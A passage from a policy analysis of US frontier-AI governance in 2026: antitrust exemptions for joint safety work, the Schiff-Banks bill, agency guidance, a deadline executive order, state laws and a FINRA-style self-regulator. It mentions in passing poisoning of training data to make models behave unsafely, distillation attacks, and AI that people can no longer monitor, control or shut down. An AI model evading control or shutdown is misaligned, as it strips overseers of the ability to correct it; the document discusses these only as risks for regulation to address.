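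The most specific evidence that antitrust law discourages useful cooperation also concerns distillation. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation attacks. He said they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it, given existing antitrust concerns". Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from an antitrust exemption, and people who helped develop a bill to provide one wrote the Just Security article that quotes him. But the companies have a commercial interest in stopping others from copying their models, so antitrust fears are a more plausible reason for their silence here than they would be for a safety measure that cost them money.

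#### A safe harbor from the agencies

The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants the agencies' new guidelines to include a safe harbor for AI safety and security, meaning the agencies would describe conduct they commit not to challenge. It mainly argues that heavy regulation will be less necessary if companies can work together on risks. It also argues that a safe harbor for security alone would have an unclear boundary, because safety and security overlap. For example, an attacker who poisons a model's training data can make the model behave unsafely.

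It adopts limits proposed by Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC. Companies would lose the protection if they made naked agreements on prices or output, shared sensitive information that the project did not need, or excluded others without a technical or investment reason. These limits address much of Ferguson's objection. They would also deny protection to a general slowdown, which is an agreement on output, and possibly to some release conditions. Because the safe harbor would be in guidelines, a subscriber could still sue over conduct that both agencies had approved.

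#### Talks without an exemption

Critics of the industry also saw room for cooperation. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" but proposed a structure for safety talks to use until better leadership arrived in Washington. Existing law already allows much of this without an exemption. AI companies could discuss tests on the terms the Justice Department set for the clothing companies in 1996. Structured talks would not protect a later agreement to delay models, however, so they would help most with the parts of the framework that carry the least legal risk.

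#### The experts' answers in November

On November 17 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published a survey of antitrust experts. The Chamber asked them whether existing law can distinguish real safety cooperation from harmful agreements, or whether companies that coordinate the rollout of new capabilities need an exemption or guidance.

Their answers fell into four groups:

- **No special treatment.** Several experts thought existing law was enough. One of them wanted regulation in advance instead, because the developers had shown that they lacked the incentive to protect the public.
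- **Guidance but no exemption.** This was the most common view. One supporter asked for "prompt (!)" replies to requests for business review letters and advisory opinions. Another thought a review letter would suit the problem well but wished for more confidence in the current agencies.
- **Guidance because existing law is not enough.** The expert who cited *Professional Engineers* preferred guidance to a statute because officials can correct it more easily when technology changes.
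- **An exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination.** At least one expert accepted this, fearing a "slippery slope" otherwise.

The Chamber did not say how many people answered, so the survey shows the range of opinion better than how common each view was. Guidance, which the experts preferred, is easy to withdraw. One expert considered this an advantage, but it is also a reason for a company not to rely on guidance when deciding whether to sign a five-year agreement. None of the published answers explains how guidance would stop a private plaintiff from seeking triple damages.

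Their preference makes more sense for the modest parts of the deadline order. A company that wants to share test results can probably do so legally already, and a letter from the Justice Department might be enough to persuade its lawyers. The companies could have requested one at any time after July 8. A request would also have shown officials exactly what the companies wanted to agree on, which would be a better basis for judging Ferguson's suspicion than their public statements.

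## How does executive action compare with legislation?

Business review letters and section 708 agreements rely on laws that Congress passed for other purposes. Congress could instead write a law for frontier AI. It could make every large developer pass safety tests, set the penalty for refusing and decide how antitrust law applies. A president cannot do these things by order but can act much sooner.

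| | Deadline order | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The president signs, and the companies have 90 days | Months or years to pass, then often another year or more before duties begin |
| Unwilling companies | May stay out, under whatever pressure existing powers allow | Must comply if they meet the law's definition |
| Penalties | Those the companies agree on, and sometimes a claim for a broken public promise | Fines and, if Congress chooses, a power to block release |
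| Antitrust protection | None from the order itself | As much as Congress grants |
| State law | Stays in force | Congress can override it or add to it |
| Durability | Any president can revoke it with a signature | Lasts until it expires or Congress repeals it |
| Court review | Few people can challenge a request; companies can challenge a command at once | Companies can challenge the law and the rules under it; some outsiders can sue an agency that misses a deadline |

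The order's one clear advantage over legislation is speed. Even a state with a willing governor can be slow. Illinois enacted a frontier AI law in July 2026, but its required audits do not start until 2028. Congress can act quickly in an emergency, as in March 2020, when it passed about $2 trillion of pandemic relief within weeks. On AI, however, Congress would probably act that quickly only after the accident that the law was supposed to prevent.

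A statute's main advantage is that it applies to companies whether or not they sign anything. A company can escape a large private penalty by leaving the agreement, but it would have to leave the American market to escape a statutory fine. Congress could also give inspectors a legal right to see test records, which would make cheating easier to detect and allow smaller fines. Neither executive action nor a statute binds a laboratory in Beijing, though a statute could keep its models off American cloud services.

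People outside the industry cannot make a president carry out the threat in his order (last row of the table). But if Congress orders an agency to issue a rule by a set date and the agency misses the deadline, a group whose members suffer a concrete harm can ask a court to order the agency to act.

Legislation's durability is a smaller advantage over executive action than it appears. Congress often writes expiry dates into laws, and an administration that dislikes a law can decline to enforce it. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can also fire the head of nearly any agency that enforces a law more aggressively than the president wants.

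### Why obeying a law is not a conspiracy

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to agreements, and a company does not make an agreement with its rivals by obeying a law. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986). Landlords in Berkeley, California, argued that the city's rent ceilings amounted to price fixing because they held all landlords to the same controlled rents. The Court held that the city had imposed the ceilings by itself, so landlords who obeyed had not conspired with one another or with the city.

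A federal law barring developers from releasing any model that fails a given test would work the same way. Google and Meta could both hold back models on the same day, for the same reason, without an antitrust exemption. They would lose that protection if they went further and agreed, for instance, to hold back models that had passed.

The principle is weaker when a law tells companies to obey each other. California once required wine merchants to charge the prices producers set, and enforced those prices without reviewing them. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that this violated the Sherman Act, because the state had only lent its authority to private price fixing. Unlike California, Congress can change the Sherman Act, but courts are reluctant to assume that it meant to. A statute that told six companies to write rules and punish one another would therefore need an explicit exemption, or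 government supervision active enough for courts to infer one.

### The antitrust exemptions drafted in 2026

Members of Congress drafted such an exemption twice in the summer of 2026. In June, Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed adding one to the annual defense bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). On July 23, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. Latta and Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced it in the House the same day.

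Both texts protect cooperation against six kinds of danger:

- AI that substantially helps someone build or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- AI that people can no longer properly monitor, control or shut down
- AI that improves itself in a way that risks one of the other dangers
- theft or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea
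- weak security that could let an intruder cause one of these harms, or that such a country could exploit.

The sponsors presented the July bill mainly as a defense against Chinese espionage. A one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), lists only sharing threat information and assistance as things companies can do. The bill goes much further, and it covers coordinated delay more broadly than Latta's amendment does.

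| | Latta's amendment, June | Schiff and Banks bill, July |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information, staff, software or data about a covered danger | Protected | Protected |
| Delaying or limiting AI to reduce a covered danger | Protects exchanges of information or assistance used to coordinate the delay | Protects coordination and "agreements" to delay |
| Advance notice of a delay | To the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission | To the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division |
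| Government approval | Not needed | Not needed |
| Who must prove good faith and a security purpose | The companies | The companies |
| How the government can stop it | Either agency can seek an injunction, and can remove the exemption by determining that the companies are in bad faith or unreasonably anticompetitive | The attorney general can win an injunction if the companies fail to prove their defense, or if the delay would probably increase danger overall |

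Under Latta's text, companies could exchange information to coordinate a pause, but a plaintiff could argue that the pause itself was still illegal. Dario Amodei's request for a waiver for safety conversations has a similar gap. The July bill prevents that argument by including the word "agreements." It also removes the Federal Trade Commission's veto. Under the June text, a chairman as suspicious of the industry as Andrew Ferguson could have ended the companies' protection by issuing his own finding.

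Both texts also cover state antitrust law, which agency guidance cannot do. They borrow a definition of antitrust law from a 2015 cybersecurity law, which includes state laws to the extent that they are consistent with federal ones. Schiff and Banks added a sentence that treats state laws as consistent unless they conflict with federal law, which makes it harder for a state attorney general to argue that a state's law falls outside the exemption.

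#### What the companies could do with it

Suppose several developers want to give the government 90 days to examine new models instead of 30. Each would fall behind if it did this alone, and a joint promise would look like an agreement to restrict output. Just Security uses a similar example to argue for the bill. The bill sets no waiting period, so the companies could begin as soon as they sent the department a notice naming the danger and the length of the delay.

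It would cover most of the deadline order's framework. Joint tests for biological weapons knowledge count as evaluating a covered danger, and a rule against releasing models that fail them is a limit on release. A coordinated slowdown might qualify too, if the companies tied it to self-improving AI and described its scope in the notice.

The companies would still have to prove their defense in court, and a trial could take years. The defense applies only if security was their "exclusive purpose", with no more than an insubstantial part of what they did serving another purpose. If subscribers sued and found an email in which an executive welcomed the pause as time to catch up with Anthropic, a judge would have to decide how substantial that motive was. The exemption would reassure a company with a narrow test and records showing no competitive motive far more than one that joined a general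 pause while it was behind.

Penalties are the least certain part. Both texts rule out price fixing, dividing markets, monopolization and boycotts, but that exclusion refers only to the clause on sharing information and assistance, not to the one on delays. If the companies jointly refused computing capacity to a developer whose model had failed a test, they could argue that they were limiting "training" to reduce a covered danger. The developer would call the refusal a boycott and cite the sponsors' announcement, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), which describes boycotts as explicitly prohibited. A group that wants to punish its members would need clearer statutory language from Congress.

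The bill also bars the government from releasing the companies' notices to the public, so customers might learn of a coordinated delay only if somebody leaked it. A section 708 agreement, by contrast, requires the attorney general's approval and public notice of meetings. A notice about an unrepaired security flaw should be confidential, but the bill gives the same protection to a notice that six companies will release nothing until summer.

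The bill's supporters included Google, the Heritage Foundation and several AI safety groups. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said that once companies can coordinate without legal risk "they lose the excuse for staying silent". This gives even people who doubt that antitrust law is holding the companies back a good reason to support an exemption. But the bill only permits cooperation, so a company that prefers to race could ignore it.

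#### What became of it in the defense bill

Legislators try to add proposals like this to the annual defense bill because Congress passes one every year. Schiff and Banks filed their version as an amendment on July 13, with wording on delays close to Latta's. The Congressional Record for that day shows that the Senate ordered it to "lie on the table", which means it waits until somebody calls it up for a vote. Gold reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year, but described it as something they had "sought" to add, which suggests that they later lost it.

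The House passed its defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Latta sponsored a separate bill that same week, which suggests that his amendment had not made it into the House text. By mid-October, the Senate version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On November 17, a former congressman was still urging Congress to pass a "clean" version without new AI chip controls (Tiahrt, 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). Negotiators can add provisions late, so it was still possible that autumn for the exemption to become law.

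The separate bill had made little progress. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists nine House co-sponsors (five Republicans and four Democrats) and no action after the bill's introduction. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, it expires and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

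### Federal proposals to bind the developers

The most detailed proposal to put duties on developers is the Great American AI Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published it on June 4, two days after Trump signed the June 2026 order. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes it as 269 pages long and names four other House members who backed it, two from each party.

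Frontier developers would have to disclose information about their models, report critical safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also lists requirements on independent verification organizations, which would check developers. The law firm DLA Piper adds in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* that the third-party audits would be mandatory and that companies could face civil penalties.

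These duties resemble those in the White House accord, but companies would face penalties for ignoring them. Although the draft does not mention antitrust, it would also solve part of the antitrust problem, because companies would not need to promise one another to have an audit if the law required one.

Most of the controversy was about a clause in the draft that would stop states from enforcing laws on AI development for three years. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but concluded that this clause made it worse than nothing as written (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). The argument for the clause is that one national rulebook is cheaper to follow than several state ones. Critics object that three years is a long time in AI, and that states couldn't respond if a new danger appeared.

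Congress had already rejected broader versions of this idea. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a similar measure (MacKenzie, *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*). That December its supporters, led by David Sacks, failed to get another into the defense bill (Insurance Journal, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025). Obernolte and Trahan offered federal duties for developers in exchange. They released the text as a discussion draft to collect comments before introducing a bill (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026), and in July Bullock was still proposing fixes to it.

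Anthropic wants a stronger law, one that goes beyond disclosure and audits. In June, Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block the release of a dangerous model. An auditor can report that a model helps people make a virus, but somebody needs the authority to keep it off the market. OpenAI's policy report that month also gave democratic governments the final say on safeguards. The two companies therefore agree in principle that a statute should come eventually, but agreeing on who may block a release is much harder.

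A bill to make government review of new models mandatory failed to advance in the Senate on September 29, the same day Trump and the six companies signed the White House accord. Mandatory review would have removed the main weakness of the June 2026 order by making every developer wait for review.

### What three states already require

Companies that sign the voluntary framework under the deadline order would still have the legal duties that some states already impose, because an executive order cannot cancel them. In December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but those laws remain in force unless a judge or Congress overrides them.

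| State | Main duties for large frontier developers | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Similar duties, and an annual independent audit | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

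The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) calls the Illinois law the first state law to require independent audits of these companies. Nvidia, mainly a chipmaker, would be covered by such laws only if it trained large enough models.

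California's law gives a voluntary agreement some legal force. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation. If the six companies agreed on common tests and each wrote them into its California framework, skipping a test could break state law. The fine is tiny compared with the $2 billion a company gains by skipping its tests in the earlier example, but customers, insurers and investors could also use the state's official finding that the company broke its word.

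A federal law that overrode state laws could therefore leave the companies with weaker duties than before, unless it replaced the duties it removed. For example, a three-year override starting in 2027 could stop Illinois's audits before the first one took place.

### A deadline set by Congress

Congress could set a deadline for the industry to write its own rules and tell an agency to write them if the industry failed, much as it did with television ratings in 1996. This would be a middle course between writing every test itself and leaving the companies alone. To add peer enforcement, Congress could put a self-regulatory organization under a federal supervisor.

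The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, a private nonprofit body that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Its legal basis is a 1938 law that let brokers form associations to police themselves under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI copies FINRA's private structure but not the legal basis and SEC oversight that give FINRA most of its strength.

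A firm that deals in securities with the public generally has to join FINRA. A firm that resigns or is expelled loses that business, so it cannot resign to avoid a fine. FINRA writes rules, but the SEC publishes most of them for comment, must approve them before they take effect, and can change them later. FINRA inspects firms, holds hearings and imposes penalties, and a firm that loses can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

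This supervision also helps with antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), an investor challenged the fixed commissions that exchange members charged. The Supreme Court found the commissions immune from antitrust law because Congress had given the SEC power over them and the SEC had used it. Price fixing is normally the clearest antitrust offense, so this immunity goes far beyond what the six companies could expect for a private agreement.

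An AI version could work as follows:

1. Congress names the dangers, defines which developers must join and gives them 90 days to submit rules on testing, release and inspection.
2. A federal agency publishes the draft for comment, and can approve it, change it or reject it.
3. If the developers submit nothing acceptable, the agency writes the rules.
4. The organization inspects its members and proposes penalties.
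5. The agency reviews serious penalties before they take effect, and a company can then go to court.

The threat in the third step is credible because the agency would already have the power and the duty to act. If one company blocked the talks, it and its rivals would all face rules they had not written, so the rivals would have a reason to press it to compromise.

FINRA is an imperfect model because its industry has thousands of firms, and no single broker can write the rules for the rest. An AI organization might have six large members, each with a strong interest in every rule and case. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members, and an AI board would need at least that safeguard. The organization would also have trouble finding inspectors who understood frontier models and had never worked for a member.

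### How much power Congress can give a private body

Congress cannot simply give AI companies power over one another. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners set working hours and wages for the whole industry, including producers that had opposed the terms. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave private parties power over companies whose interests might conflict with their own.

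Congress tried again in 1937 with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers worked under the commission and did not make the law themselves, a distinction on which FINRA also depends.

Recent cases test how much supervision is enough.

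| Case | Private body | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *Association of American Railroads* (D.C. Circuit, 2016) | Amtrak, which shares tracks with freight railroads and helped write performance standards for using them | The court held that a self-interested company may not regulate its competitors in this way |
| Horse racing cases (2022–2025) | An authority that writes and enforces racing rules under the Federal Trade Commission | After one court objected, Congress let the commission change the rules; appeals courts still split over enforcement, and the Supreme Court sent two cases back in 2025 |
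| *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (D.C. Circuit, 2024) | FINRA | The court barred FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC could review the decision |
| *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) | A company that calculates what telephone carriers owe to a federal fund | The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement because the agency made the final decision |

The racing cases are the most relevant to peer enforcement. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit upheld the authority's rulemaking, because the commission could now rewrite its rules, but rejected its power to investigate and punish. The judges objected that the commission could review a penalty only after private officials had decided whom to investigate and charge. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits thought the commission had enough control. The Supreme Court told the Fifth and Eighth Circuits to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*, which concerned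 calculations rather than punishment.

A careful AI statute would let the agency direct investigations as well as review verdicts, and would keep rivals off the panels that judge individual companies. If an organization must wait for the government before it expels a member, as in *Alpine*, that member may keep releasing models in the meantime. Congress could solve this by letting the agency itself suspend a release for a few weeks on evidence of serious danger and then hold a hearing quickly.

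None of these limits would stop six companies from making a voluntary agreement among themselves. The private delegation doctrine concerns power that the law imposes on people without their consent.

### The Congress of 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). Even before any bill passes, a committee could use subpoenas to demand the text of the secret review framework under the June 2026 order, or to ask the accord's signers whether they had hired their auditors by December 31.

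Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that strong legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of both houses, and most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to reach a final vote. Trump resisted new safety rules in September, so a bill's supporters would have to change his mind, win over many Republicans or attach the bill to something he wanted, such as the next defense bill.

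Congress has passed AI measures through the annual defense bill, though mostly modest ones. The bill that became law in December 2025 set up a committee of senior defense officials to forecast advanced AI and plan for its risks, according to Lawfare. A mandatory test would meet much more resistance because, unlike the committee, it would place a burden on companies.

An antitrust exemption is more likely to pass than a power to block models, because it has sponsors in both parties and imposes no duty on anyone. If Congress passed the exemption first, it would give the companies something they want and risk losing leverage to secure the duties it wants from them. It could avoid this by putting the exemption and the duties in one bill, so that only developers that accept outside testing could use the exemption.

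### Acting by order first

The first argument for an executive order is timing. If the president signed one in early December 2026, the companies' 90-day deadline would fall about two months into the new Congress. Even if their draft failed, lawmakers would learn which tests the companies accept, which they reject and who held up the talks. The developers have also been running tests for biological weapons knowledge for years, and few people in Congress could write one.

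A voluntary AI safety practice has become law in California, but Congress has not made it federal law. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. California's legislature later required large developers to publish and follow such frameworks. The earlier promise had shown that frameworks were practical, which made it harder for companies to argue that the law was impossible to follow.

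Opponents of an order fear that it would relieve the pressure on Congress to pass a statute. A company that has just signed a framework at the White House can ask senators to wait and see whether it works, and busy senators may be glad to wait. Sacks made this kind of argument when he described the accord as companies "accepting responsibility." Internet companies got more time in 1998 for a similar reason, and Congress never passed the general privacy law that the Federal Trade Commission later requested.

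The Senate's mandatory review bill failed on the day of the accord. That is consistent with this fear but is weak evidence for it, because most bills fail and this one might have failed anyway. The privacy case is better evidence because the delay was deliberate, but nobody knows whether Congress would have passed a law in 1998 if the commission had asked for one.

The effect of an order probably depends on how the president deals with Congress. If he sends Congress a bill on the day he signs the order, the companies negotiate under the threat of pending legislation, as the television executives did. The companies have good reason to agree that no law is needed if he calls the framework a substitute for one. He could also give the order an expiry date to make clear that it is temporary. That would encourage a company that wanted common rules to lobby for a statute, but a company that disliked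 them could sign the framework, lobby against the statute and wait for the order to lapse.
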